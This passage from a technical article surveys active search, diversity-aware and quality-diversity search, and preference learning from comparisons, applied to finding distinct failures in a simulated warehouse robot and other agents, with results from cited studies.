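| ENS | 30.7 | 189 | 308 | 94.5 | 466 | 815 |

In 500 tests, a random search would find about 28 papers or 20 alloys on average, so even the greedy rule is a large improvement. Looking further ahead adds less. With the same number of tests, ENS found 22% more papers than the two-step rule but only 3% more alloys, because nine out of ten greedy tests on the alloys already found a target.

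ENS also starts slowly. In the 500-test search for papers, it was behind every rule except the half-random one for the first 80 tests. It also needs to be given the true budget. After 100 tests, a version set for a budget of 900 had found 25.9 papers, compared with 30.7 for the version set for 100. A designer who might have to stop the simulator early should give ENS the smaller budget.

Garnett and colleagues had run a similar experiment on an earlier version of the paper list. With 500 tests, the greedy rule found 167 targets, the two-step rule 180 and a three-step rule 187. The two-step rule found only 155 in the later experiment. That difference of 25 is almost as large as the 34-target gap between ENS and the two-step rule in the later experiment, so the three-step rule's 187 can't be compared directly with the 189 for ENS.

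The drug experiments were larger, with 240 searches for compounds that act on a particular biological target. Each search could test 500 compounds from a list of over 100,000. ENS found an average of 303 active compounds with one way of describing the molecules and 276 with another, compared with 289 and 255 for the greedy rule. The researchers also fitted the same nearest-neighbour model to about 5,000 randomly chosen compounds and tested the 500 it rated highest. This found only 189 and 134 active compounds, even though the model started with ten times as many labels as each search was allowed. The searches did better because they could use each result to choose the next compound.

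That advantage shrinks when a designer runs several simulators at once, because the search has to choose some tests before seeing the results of others. Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery*, measured the loss on ten of the drug lists. When the greedy rule chose 100 compounds at a time instead of one, the number it found fell from 270 to 208. For a version of ENS designed for batches, the number fell from 295 to 264. A simpler way to fill a batch is to choose one compound at a time and pretend each has failed, which steers the next choice away from those already chosen. With ENS and batches of 100, this method found 241 compounds, whereas pretending each had succeeded found only 149.

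Agent scenarios may lack the well-developed similarity measures that exist for papers and compounds. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence from agents. Its method predicts failures using both the real target system and a test system that is easier to run, and it favours unfamiliar scenarios. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to grasp and lift objects, and each run was scored only as a success or a failure. A version that didn't favour unfamiliar scenarios did about as well as random testing, which the researchers attribute to its relying too heavily on the failures in its starting data. This result supports exploration with yes-or-no labels, but the method doesn't use ENS or the other lookahead rules, so it can't show how well those rules work on agents.

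### The worst near-miss or the most near-misses

*Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (2021) describes active search as Bayesian optimisation with yes-or-no observations and a cumulative reward, meaning that every find counts towards the reward, not only the best one.

Suppose the closest pass so far in the warehouse is 0.2 metres, and the search has to choose between two scenarios. The first has a predicted gap of 0.4 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second has a predicted gap of 0.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.4.

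| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a gap below 0.5 metres | 98% | 40% |
| Chance of a gap below 0.2 metres | 0.003% | 16% |
| Expected improvement on 0.2 metres | practically 0 | 3.3 centimetres |

Greedy active search runs the first scenario because it is almost certain to be another close pass. Bayesian optimisation with expected improvement runs the second because the first has almost no chance of setting a new record. ENS might also run the second if a close pass there would make close passes more likely in many other scenarios.

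Bayesian optimisation suits a designer who wants to know how near the robot can come to a worker, while active search suits one who needs many examples to review or use for repairs. Other searches look for only one example. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) stops its failure search at the first catastrophic failure, so it measures success by how few runs that takes.

Active search works best when it has a target to start from, as the searches for papers, alloys and compounds all did. A warehouse designer who starts with ten random runs has only about an 18% chance of seeing a close pass among them. Until one turns up, the nearest-neighbour model can only lower the probabilities around the runs already tested. The greedy rule therefore spreads its tests over untested parts of the list, which may not find a close pass much sooner than random testing would.

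After a pass at 0.51 metres, a Gaussian process fitted to the recorded gaps would give similar scenarios a higher chance of a close pass. The designer can use the Gaussian process to calculate each scenario's chance of a gap below 0.5 metres and give those probabilities to the greedy rule. The search still counts finds, but the recorded gaps can guide it before the first one.

Counting finds also has a drawback, because the twelfth late-braking case adds as much to the total as the first example of a new problem. Two variants address this. Nguyen and Garnett (2023) give less credit for each further find of the same kind in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*. Constraint active search looks for varied candidates that all meet set thresholds, and Lee, Cheng and McCourt (2022) extend it in *Achieving Diversity in Objective Space for Sample-Efficient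 Search of Multiobjective Optimization Problems*.

### When the label is wrong

The basic version of active search assumes that one test settles a candidate's label, so a mistaken label of 1 can waste a large part of the budget. Suppose a sensor fault makes an ordinary warehouse run look like a close pass. With γ at 0.1, the nearest-neighbour model raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.55 for each neighbouring scenario that has no other tested neighbours, and the greedy rule starts testing those scenarios. If they are all neighbours of one another, it takes nine ordinary results to bring the probability back to 0.1. If the designer had set γ at 0.02, the true share of close passes, it would take 49 ordinary results to return to 0.02, which is nearly the whole night. Rerunning a surprising find before acting on it takes only one extra run.

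A mistaken label of 0 is harder to notice. If a scenario produces a close pass only occasionally and its one run looks safe, the search removes it from the candidates and lowers the probabilities of its neighbours.

An alternative is to give each scenario a probability of failure and let the search run it more than once. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, did this with a language-model agent, GPT-4o, that handled airline bookings. They had a log of 824 runs covering 70 scenarios, and the agent could pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Their simplest version estimates a scenario's failure probability as

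(1 + failures) / (2 + runs)

At each step, the method uses Thompson sampling to draw a plausible failure probability for every scenario, multiplies each probability by the scenario's impact score from 1 to 5, and runs the scenario with the highest result. The researchers set the impact scores in advance and gave a 5 to scenarios involving an irreversible action. A fuller version also uses features of the scenarios, such as whether they involve a payment, to predict failures in scenarios it has not yet run.

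With 50 runs, the fuller version collected 215 of a possible 250 impact points, compared with 62 for spreading the runs evenly. With 700 runs, the relative gap was smaller, at 1,054 against 858. But the paper's cost figures imply that the 50 runs contained about 44 failures for the search and about 22 for the even spread. Failures were therefore common in this log, and part of the search's advantage came from impact scores it had from the start. Repeated failures in the same scenario also count as separate finds, and the log has between 6 and 17 runs of each scenario, so all 50 runs could have come from fewer than ten scenarios. The number of different scenarios that failed would be more useful to a designer choosing clips.

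### When the designer redraws the line

The label can also change when the designer redefines "notable", for example to take the robot's speed into account. If the software saved the distance and speed throughout each run, it can quickly relabel all 50 runs and refit the surrogate. If it saved only "yes" or "no", someone has to review the recordings or run the scenarios again.

But the search has already run its tests, and it chose them to find targets under the old definition. Parashar and colleagues' experiment with a four-legged robot shows how much the definition can matter. The robot had to move at commanded speeds, and a run counted as a failure if the average error exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, about 60% of the runs chosen by their method were failures, compared with 50% for a rival method called BAMS. At 0.8, both methods had about 30%. At 1.0, their method had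 20% and BAMS had none. The experiment was small, with two repeats of 30 tests each. Still, a designer who started with BAMS and a threshold of 0.8 would have had no reason to think it was the worse method, and would have had no examples of failure if the threshold later rose to 1.0.

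## Finding different behaviours instead of near-duplicates

Active search counts every find equally, so an overnight search can return only versions of one fault and still score well. Nguyen and Garnett show this with a toy problem whose targets lie near the centre and the four corners of a square. ENS, the rule that plans for the whole remaining budget, found many targets but took far too many from the centre, where they were most common and easiest to recognise. Drug researchers have the same problem, because screening for the most hits tends to produce compounds with very similar structures, which are less useful in later work.

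### Less credit for each repeat

Nguyen and Garnett divide the targets into classes, such as late braking and a blocked camera, and score a search by

utility = sum over the classes of ln(1 + finds in the class)

Four finds in one class score ln 5, or 1.61. Two finds in each of two classes score 2 × ln 3, or 2.20.

For the last test of the night, the best choice is the candidate with the largest expected gain. If the search has already made n finds in a class, the gain is

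gain from x = sum over the classes of P(x is in the class) × ln((2 + n) / (1 + n))

Suppose the warehouse search has found 11 late-braking cases. A twelfth would add 0.080 to the utility, while the first example of a new problem would add 0.693. A scenario with a 90% chance of late braking is worth 0.072, and one with an 11% chance of showing a new problem is worth 0.076, so the search tests the second. The designer can also give a class extra weight, for example if blocked cameras are more worrying than late braking.

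When returns diminish, greedy selection is often guaranteed to do well: a fixed batch built by always adding the item with the largest gain is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible batch. Nguyen and Garnett prove that a search has no such guarantee, because each result also gives information about other candidates. Their theorem extends Jiang and colleagues' result about polynomial-time rules to any utility that is positive, grows without limit and has diminishing returns.

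Their practical rule, *diversity-aware active search* (DAS), works like ENS, which assumes that the search will choose all its remaining tests at once. ENS can simply add up their probabilities, but with a logarithm an exact calculation would have to cover every combination of labels, which is about a trillion combinations for 20 tests and four classes. DAS instead takes the logarithm of the expected number of finds:

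estimated utility = sum over the classes of ln(1 + n + total probability of the class among the remaining tests)

This estimate is too high. Suppose two independent tests each have a 50% chance of finding the same class. The expected number of finds is one, so the estimate is ln 2, or 0.69, but the true average utility is 0.62. If the two tests always share a label, the true average is only 0.55. DAS uses the estimate anyway because it has to repeat the calculation for every candidate and every possible label.

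In one experiment, each search could test 500 compounds from a list of over 100,000, which included 14 small classes of active compounds. ENS found 428 active compounds on average. A version of DAS that used square roots instead of logarithms found only 328, but they were spread much more evenly across the classes, and its logarithmic utility was 34.0, compared with 17.0 for ENS. A search that found equal numbers in every class would need 10.4 finds per class to score 34.0, but only 2.4 to score 17.0. The logarithmic version of DAS scored 31.5, which suggests that the exact shape of the utility curve matters less than having diminishing returns at all. Rotating through the classes and testing the most likely candidate for each scored 24.9.

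DAS scored only slightly higher than ENS where targets were common. On a list of research papers where 31% were targets, spread over nine classes, DAS scored 34.5 and ENS scored 32.5.

DAS needs to know the number of classes in advance, and each test has to reveal the candidate's class. The warehouse simulator reports a gap but not its cause. Someone could write a rule that recognises late braking from when the brakes came on, but probably only after watching a clip of it, and a problem that nobody has thought of would have no class.

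### Covering the inputs or covering the outcomes

Constraint active search asks the designer for thresholds instead of classes. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the original version looks for candidates that meet every threshold and have inputs as varied as possible. Its acquisition function is *expected coverage improvement*. Each satisfactory candidate covers the inputs within a distance r of its own, and the search runs the test with the largest expected increase in coverage. With a single input, this is roughly

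expected new coverage = chance of meeting the thresholds × length newly covered

Suppose r is two steps of walking speed, so an isolated find covers four steps. A scenario one step from an earlier find would add one step of new coverage, so a 90% chance of a close pass gives it an expected gain of 0.9 steps. A scenario far from any find would add four steps, so a 30% chance gives it an expected gain of 1.2 steps, and the search tests this one instead.

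Varied inputs don't guarantee varied behaviour. The following table describes three warehouse clips, of which the designer has time for two.

| | Load setting | Gap | Robot's speed at the closest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 1 | 0.3 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Clip B | 4 | 0.3 m | 1.5 m/s |
| Clip C | 2 | 0.3 m | 0.2 m/s |

In A and B the robot brakes late. In C it stops in time and then rolls backwards past the worker. Picking the two clips with the most different loads gives A and B, which show the same fault, while comparing what the robot did gives C and one of the others. The distance between inputs still helps an engineer find out how wide a range of loads leads to late braking, and the software can calculate it before running any tests. Until a test is over, the software has to estimate the distance between behaviours from a surrogate's predictions.

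In Nguyen and Garnett's drug experiment, expected coverage improvement scored 19.6, only slightly better than ENS. Spreading the tests over different molecular structures therefore did little to balance the classes.

Lee and colleagues explain that evenly spread inputs can give tightly bunched results because a large part of the input space may lead to nearly the same outcome. Their own rule, the *likelihood of metric satisfaction*, is the probability that a test will meet every threshold and produce an outcome at least a distance r from all earlier outcomes.

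*Multi-Objective Coverage via Constraint Active Search* (Siam, Liu and Liu, 2026) also measures coverage among outcomes, but it gives partial credit to candidates that partly overlap earlier results. Its method, MOC-CAS, uses the upper confidence bound as an optimistic prediction of each measured property. If any of these predictions misses its threshold, the candidate scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the volume of acceptable outcomes that are within distance r of the predicted outcome and not covered by any earlier result.

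The experiments compared MOC-CAS with other methods on four lists of a million molecules each, with five measured properties, 220 tests per search and four repeats. MOC-CAS found the largest number of acceptable molecules and left the smallest gaps in the range of acceptable outcomes. Greedy active search came fairly close, and all the methods performed similarly in the early rounds, when the surrogates had little data. A warehouse search with 50 runs might not get much beyond that stage. The comparison also omitted expected coverage improvement, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from measuring outcomes instead of inputs.

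The designer has to choose r, which sets how far apart two results must be to count as different. If r is 5 centimetres, passes at 30 and 36 centimetres are separate outcomes. Siam and colleagues tried three values, and the largest gave the most acceptable molecules and slightly better coverage.

### Novelty search on a small budget

*Novelty search* has no thresholds and no score for good or bad behaviour. It describes each run by a few behaviour descriptors, such as the robot's speed at the closest point, and looks for runs unlike those on record:

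novelty = average distance to the k most similar recorded behaviours

Novelty search usually uses an evolutionary algorithm. It randomly changes a population of candidates and keeps the most novel, which can take thousands of runs. *BEACON* (Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, 2024) uses Gaussian processes to reduce the number of runs. It fits one to each behaviour descriptor and draws a random curve from each, as in Thompson sampling. It then runs the candidate whose behaviour, as predicted by these curves, is the most novel.

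Suppose the recorded speeds are 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5 metres per second and k is 2. A candidate with a drawn speed of 0.9 is 0.5 and 0.6 from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.55. A second candidate, with a drawn speed of 2.5, is 1.0 and 2.1 from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1.55. BEACON runs the second candidate because its novelty is higher. To avoid mistaking noise for novelty, BEACON compares the drawn value with the surrogate's predictions for the tested candidates instead of their raw results. In an experiment with added noise, this version found more behaviours than one that used the raw results, and the difference grew as the noise increased.

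Tang and colleagues divided the possible outcomes into equal intervals and counted how many each search reached. On standard test functions with 4 to 12 inputs, BEACON reached more than 90% of the intervals in nearly every case. On a harder function with two outcomes and a grid of 100 cells, it reached nearly 80% of the cells, while some well-known novelty searches reached less than 10%. BEACON needs more computation per test than the other methods, so the researchers recommend it for systems in which each test takes minutes or longer, which would include a ten-minute warehouse run.

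Like other surrogates, BEACON's works less well with many inputs, because almost every pair of candidates is then far apart. *TR-BEACON*, by Tang, Chakrabarty and Paulson, restricts the search to a box around the tested candidate with the most unusual outcome. The box doubles in size after ten tests in a row that increase the overall spread of outcomes. It halves once the number of consecutive tests without an increase equals the number of inputs.

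In one test, TR-BEACON set the 24 weights of a small neural network that steers a ball through a maze. The descriptors were the ball's final coordinates. TR-BEACON reached the goal within 300 attempts in all 30 repeats. An evolutionary novelty search reached it in 77% of repeats, random search in 53% and the original BEACON in 47%. A form of expected improvement that optimised directly for getting the ball closer to the goal succeeded in only 23%, because it kept getting stuck at walls.

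With 24 inputs, BEACON did slightly worse than random search, so a surrogate did not help on its own. The maze also suits novelty search unusually well, because a search that tries to reach every final position will eventually reach the goal. The candidates were controllers for the ball, whereas a designer with a finished agent would search over scenarios.

### An archive with one example per cell

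*Quality-diversity search* combines novelty with a score. The best-known algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses the descriptors as the axes of a grid. One axis might be the robot's speed at the closest point and the other how long it had been braking. Each cell holds its *elite*, the highest-scoring candidate found so far for that kind of behaviour. MAP-Elites repeatedly picks elites at random, alters them and runs the altered candidates. It stores each one that scores higher than the current elite of its cell or falls in an empty cell. It never compares a close pass at high speed with one at low speed, so a single severe fault can't fill the whole grid.

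MAP-Elites also needs a lot of runs. Kent, Gaier and colleagues, in *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search*, fit one Gaussian process to the score and another to each descriptor. The descriptor models are necessary because nobody knows which cell a candidate belongs to until it has been run. The acquisition function is

value of x = sum over the cells of P(x lands in the cell) × expected improvement on the cell's elite

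An empty cell counts as having a score of zero, so the search favours candidates that might fill one. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of landing in an occupied cell, where the expected improvement is 0.05, and a 30% chance of landing in an empty one, where the expected improvement is 0.6. Its value is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.215, and most of that comes from the empty cell, even though the candidate is less likely to land there.

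This can mislead the search if no behaviour can land in the empty cell, because a candidate near the border would keep a high value for as long as the surrogate predicted that it might cross over. BOP-Elites therefore ignores a cell if the candidate's probability of landing there is below a cutoff, which rises towards 50% as the descriptor models improve.

In one experiment, the algorithms had to find settings for a four-jointed arm that put its hand in as many places as possible while keeping the joint settings similar to one another. The table gives the total score of all the elites. Except in the last row, the searches had 1,000 tests for 100 cells and 1,250 for 625 cells. SPHEN is an earlier method that also uses surrogates for the score and the descriptors.

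| | 100 cells | 625 cells |
|---|---|---|
| BOP-Elites | 85.1 | 500 |
| SPHEN | 84.5 | 464 |
| MAP-Elites | 50.3 | 140 |
| MAP-Elites with 50,000 tests | 84.2 | 493 |

BOP-Elites did better with 1,250 tests than MAP-Elites did with 50,000, but not on a grid of 2,500 cells, where 1,250 tests could not fill even half the archive. There it scored a total of 987, compared with 1,742 for MAP-Elites. Kent and colleagues addressed this by training the surrogates on the 625-cell grid and using them to suggest a candidate for each of the 2,500 cells. These suggestions totalled 1,765 when checked, but a designer would have to run each one to get a clip.

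Their experiments suggest that twice as many tests as cells is often enough. The warehouse's 50 runs would then cover 25 cells, or two descriptors with five levels each. They also recommend running ten starting tests per input before relying on the surrogates, which would use 30 of the 50 runs for the three inputs. Adding a third descriptor with five levels would raise the number of cells to 125, far more than one night's 50 runs could fill.

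### Different faults in trained agents

*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites and an evolutionary novelty search, both without surrogates, to look for faults in finished agents, which neither BEACON nor BOP-Elites was built to do. The agents' tasks were landing a spacecraft, walking on two legs over obstacles, and driving a taxi around a grid. The candidates were starting conditions, and MAP-Elites kept the one with the lowest total reward in each cell. For the lander, the descriptors were its horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground.

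The researchers repeated each search ten times, using 5,000 runs and a grid of 2,500 cells each time. They also tested MDPFuzz, a tool that favours starting conditions that lead to unfamiliar sequences of states. The table compares the results with those of random testing. A "kind of fault" is a cell that contains at least one failure.

| | Walker | Lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults, MAP-Elites | +30% | +206% | +12% |
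| Faults, novelty search | +56% | +152% | −23% |
| Faults, MDPFuzz | +17% | about the same | −27% |
| Kinds of fault, MAP-Elites | no clear change | +189% | no clear change |
| Kinds of fault, novelty search | no clear change | +138% | no clear change |

Mazouni and colleagues conclude that quality-diversity search finds more diverse faults, but only the lander results support this. Even there, the number of kinds rose roughly in line with the number of faults, so a typical fault was no more likely to be a new kind than under random testing. On the walker, the searches found 30% to 56% more faults but hardly any new kinds, at least as measured on the grid. Novelty search's results also varied a lot between runs, and the researchers recommend MAP-Elites as the steadier choice.

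The time needed for the runs is another obstacle. At ten minutes each, 5,000 warehouse runs would take 35 days, and on the lander the two searches led in the number of kinds of fault found only after about 2,000 runs.

### What the descriptors leave out

Someone has to choose the descriptors and define the grid before the search begins, although in interactive versions the designer can steer the search as it runs. Kent and colleagues leave the choice to the decision-maker. Mazouni and colleagues used descriptors that other researchers had designed by hand for the same tasks.

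They also measured diversity without the descriptors, by comparing the final states of the failed runs. For the lander, these states were up to 30% less varied than under random testing, even though the failures filled almost three times as many cells. The researchers' explanation is that the spacecraft touched down in many places and at many speeds, then hit the same edge of the landscape while trying to slide to the landing pad. The descriptors recorded only the first touchdown, so a designer who watched one clip per cell might see ten different landings followed by the same crash.

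The walker's descriptors were averages over the whole run, so a single stumble in an otherwise normal walk would barely change them. To test how much the choice of descriptors mattered, the researchers tried four pairs on the walker. Compared with random testing, novelty search found anywhere from about 20% fewer faults to 90% more, depending on the pair. MAP-Elites found 11.5% to 30% more with every pair, because it also uses the reward to guide the search.

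A designer can make the grid finer where small differences matter. Tang and colleagues did this in a materials problem by dividing the most useful combinations of strength and absorbency into smaller cells. A version of BEACON that avoids cells it has already filled reached every cell within 50 tests, while most of the other methods had reached only around 90% of them after 200. In the warehouse, the grid could have narrow cells for high-speed passes and a single wide cell for everything below walking pace. But the designer would then see at most one slow pass per archive, even if the slow passes had many different causes.

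### Picking the ten clips

The software should save every run from the overnight search, not just those in the archive. The archive keeps one run per cell, so if two different faults land in the same cell, it discards the milder one. If every run is saved, the designer can choose clips from all of them, using descriptors that nobody had thought of before the search.

Choosing clips is easier than searching because the results are already known. Nguyen and Garnett built their greedy batch rule to estimate the value of future tests, but it also works here. The software adds the clip that increases utility most, updates the counts and repeats. When the class of every clip is known, this gives the best possible set, because adding a clip from one class doesn't change the gain from adding a clip from another class.

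In the earlier example, 12 of the 14 close passes were late braking. The greedy rule with logarithms first takes one clip of each problem, then fills the remaining seven places with late braking because nothing else is left. The designer sees all three problems but still watches eight clips of late braking.

If there are no classes, the software can use distances between behaviours. Each clip represents all the finds within r of it. The software first picks the clip that represents the most finds, then repeatedly picks the one that represents the most of the remaining finds. One late-braking clip might represent all 12, so three clips would cover everything. The 63% guarantee applies here because the finds are fixed and each new clip adds less as coverage grows. If there are more kinds of fault than places, this method favours common faults and leaves out rare ones. Picking the clips that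 are farthest apart includes rare faults, but it also includes sensor glitches because they look unlike everything else.

The designer doesn't have to fill all ten places with finds. With the logarithmic rule, the fourth late-braking clip adds 0.22 to the utility and the fifth adds 0.18. If the software stops when the gain falls below 0.2, it picks four clips of late braking and one of each other problem. The remaining four places can go to randomly drawn runs that scored as safe, where the designer might notice something that neither the score nor the descriptors measure.

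## Letting the designer's answers steer the search

The designer's reactions to the ten clips show where the score was wrong. In the warehouse, the designer accepted a slow pass at 0.45 metres and objected to a fast one at 0.7 metres, although the score rated the slow pass as worse. The software can use such reactions to learn a better score for the next night's search. It can also look for situations in which the agent's reward function leads to behaviour the designer would reject.

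### Learning a score from comparisons

It is hard to rate one clip on a numerical scale and then apply the same scale to the next, but much easier to say which of two clips is better. The usual model of these answers assumes that each behaviour has a hidden value f. The further f(a) is above f(b), the more likely the designer is to prefer behaviour a to behaviour b:

chance of preferring a to b = Φ((f(a) − f(b)) / (√2 σ))

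Φ is the same bell-curve area as in expected improvement, and σ is larger for a designer whose answers are less consistent. When σ is 0.5, the designer prefers the higher-valued behaviour about 92% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 61% of the time if they differ by 0.2. If the values are equal, the designer is equally likely to choose either behaviour.

A Gaussian process can model the hidden values, but the software has only the designer's answers to fit it to. It looks for the set of values that makes those answers probable while staying close to the prior. It then fits a bell curve around that set, so each behaviour gets a mean and a standard deviation as usual. (This shortcut is the Laplace approximation. The exact result is no longer a Gaussian process, because a comparison shows only which value is higher.)

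Suppose the values of two unrelated clips both start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the designer prefers the first clip, the best-fitting values are about 0.38 and −0.38. The value of a third clip, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first and none with the second, rises from 0 to 0.30, although the designer has never seen that clip.

A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so it matters which pairs the designer sees. The software picks the pair with the largest information gain, calculated as in BALD. This favours pairs whose answer the model can't predict but the designer could give with confidence. Two identical clips give no gain, because the answer would be random whatever the designer values.

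In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fitted a Gaussian process to comparisons of robot behaviours, which gave each behaviour a value, and also chose which comparisons to ask for. Earlier researchers had fitted Gaussian processes to comparisons without choosing which ones to ask for. Others had chosen the comparisons, but with a model that predicted only the answer for a pair.

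The researchers first used simulated people, who compared trajectories of a car and of a robot that knocks a falling capsule into a basket. On both tasks, the model learned faster from chosen questions than from random ones. Most randomly generated trajectories were dull (the car just edged back and forth), so the researchers built a test set of trajectories that differed from one another. They warn that on a test set full of dull trajectories, random questions can look as good as or better than chosen ones. The same would be true in a warehouse where nearly every run is uneventful.

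Ten people then taught a real robot arm a kind of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores, and the robot had to learn from comparisons which shot that person would like best. It could vary only the speed and angle of the shot. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions as a test. The linear model in the table adds up weighted features.

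| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of the final shot, 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear model, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

There were only 50 test answers, so 74% and 62% differ by about six answers, and the ratings are stronger evidence. The linear model can represent a preference for faster shots or for shots further to the left, but not for a target in the middle, so its best shot always lay at the edge of the range. Even with well-chosen questions, the model couldn't represent what people wanted.

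### Separating what happened from how much it matters

A surrogate that predicts the designer's opinion directly from the warehouse settings has to learn both how the robot behaves and what the designer thinks of that behaviour. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate Gaussian process for each task. The first predicts measured outcomes, such as the gap and the robot's speed, from the scenario. The second predicts the designer's judgement from those outcomes and is trained on comparisons.

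To choose a test, SEED-SET adds up three quantities:

value of a scenario = information about outcomes + expected information about the judgement + expected judgement

If one scenario scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 on these three terms and another scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the search ranks the second higher, because its total is 0.9 rather than 0.7. The terms have no weights, so the scale of the judgement values affects how much the search explores. The method chooses two scenarios at a time because it needs a pair to compare.

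The preferred scenarios can be bad ones. In one experiment, a drone had to find fires and decide whether to spray a retardant. The instructions favoured scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading, which steered the search towards the hardest cases. A warehouse designer could do the same by choosing the clip that worries them more.

The other main experiment placed energy units on a power grid, with up to 40 inputs and four measured outcomes. On the larger grid, a single Gaussian process that predicted the judgement directly from the inputs made little progress, while the two-part model found scenarios that scored much better. In the drone task, searching only for information worked less well than searching only for high predicted judgements. Using all three terms worked best, but only modestly better than using predicted judgements alone.

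The language model GPT-4o, not a person, made the comparisons by following written criteria such as "serve under-supplied areas first, then keep the cost down". The researchers then scored the power-grid scenarios with a formula that rewarded coverage of those areas and subtracted half the cost. The only human answers came from an existing dataset of travel choices, which they used in a separate check. The GPT-4o tests show that the search can recover a rule that someone has already put into words, but not that it could learn the judgement of a designer who only knows what looks wrong.

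SEED-SET also assumes that someone has listed every relevant outcome in advance. If no outcome records where the robot waits, the second model cannot distinguish a clip of the robot waiting in front of a fire exit from a clip with the same gap and speed in which it waits elsewhere. Designer answers that depend on that difference would then look like noise.

### Questions that show progress

People who teach a robot expect to see it improve, but the most informative questions may hide that improvement. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Improving through Interaction*. The software learns most from a question when its current estimate of the person's preferences rates all the options equally. Once that estimate is nearly right, the person also likes the options about equally, and all of them may be mediocre.

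For example, a designer might care only about smoothness, not the height of the robot's arm. Once the software has learned this, it gives two motions with average smoothness the same score even if their heights are very different, so it may ask the designer to compare them. The designer keeps seeing average motions even though the software has little left to learn.

The designer's answers can instead move the search directly. CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary method, draws candidates from a normal distribution centred on its current best guess. The designer ranks them, and the distribution shifts towards the higher-ranked ones and stretches in directions that have led to improvement. The candidates get better, but because they come from one distribution, they often look too alike to rank reliably.

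Dennler and colleagues' method, CMA-ES-IG, draws many candidates from the cloud, sorts them into one group for each option in the question, and shows the person the centre of each group. The options are therefore different enough to tell apart but still come from the region the person has liked so far.

The researchers first tried this with 100 simulated users, who each ranked four trajectories 30 times. The table shows how closely the estimated preference matched the true one, averaged over the session. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

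| | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 32 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain alone | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| CMA-ES alone | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| CMA-ES-IG | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The software learned more from questions chosen purely for information gain when there were few features, but CMA-ES-IG did better with 16 or 32. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG took about 5 milliseconds to choose a question, compared with about 6 seconds for information gain. The options it showed were also better on average than those of either other method, whatever the number of features.

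Fourteen people then taught two real robots by ranking three motions at a time. One was an arm that handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and the other was a small tabletop robot that used gestures to look happy, sad or angry.

| | CMA-ES-IG | CMA-ES alone | Information gain alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the robot seemed to adapt, 0 to 8 | 5.18 | 4.69 | 4.48 |
| Ease of use, 0 to 8 | 5.50 | 4.87 | 5.13 |
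| Overall ranking, 0 (last) to 2 (first) | 1.48 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

People clearly preferred CMA-ES-IG to information gain overall, though they did not find it significantly easier to use. These ratings are impressions, and the study couldn't check which method had learned people's preferences best because true preferences can't be observed directly. Based on the simulations, information gain would have a slight lead with the 4 to 6 features in each task. A designer who will answer 15 questions and then stop might therefore do better with information gain, even though people liked it least, but a designer who has to answer every morning for a month may give up on it.

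### Steering through an archive

Comparisons can also guide a search through an archive of behaviours. In one of their simulated tasks, Dennler and colleagues used quality-diversity search to build a collection of spacecraft landings. A neural network with random weights supplied the four descriptors, so they had no meaning a person could name. The simulated users only ranked landings and never saw the descriptors, yet the search moved towards the part of the archive they preferred. CMA-ES-IG again showed them good landings earlier than the other methods did.

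Each suggestion had to be a landing from the collection, so the rankings could not lead to a behaviour that the archive lacked. An *interactive* quality-diversity search removes this limit by adding new runs where the designer has shown interest. MAP-Elites normally picks elites at random and alters them. If the designer points to a few cells, the software can pick elites from those cells more often, or divide the cells into smaller ones to hold more examples.

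In the warehouse example, the archive might have 25 cells, and the designer might mark three that contain fast passes. If the software picked elites at random from a full archive, about six of 50 new runs would start from those three cells. If it devoted 70% of the runs to them, 35 would. The other 15 would start from elites among the remaining 22 cells, so the search may still find a problem the designer has not yet seen.

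### When the reward function is wrong

So far, the designer has judged behaviour directly. But most designers also write a reward function, and the agent follows it in situations they never considered. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and only for the environments the designer had in mind. Their model says that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in those environments:

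chance of writing reward r ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that r produces there)

A larger β means a more careful designer. Working backwards from this formula gives a probability for each possible true reward. If none of the training aisles had a wet floor, rewards that differ only in how they treat wet floors produce the same behaviour in training, so they all remain plausible. The robot then has a reason to be cautious the first time it encounters a wet floor.

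Mindermann and colleagues' active version narrows down those possibilities by asking the designer questions. Each question offers a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the one that works best in the training environment. Even if every option is imperfect, the choice gives some information about how the designer would trade one fault against another. In simulated tests, asking these questions led to better behaviour in new environments than inverse reward design without them.

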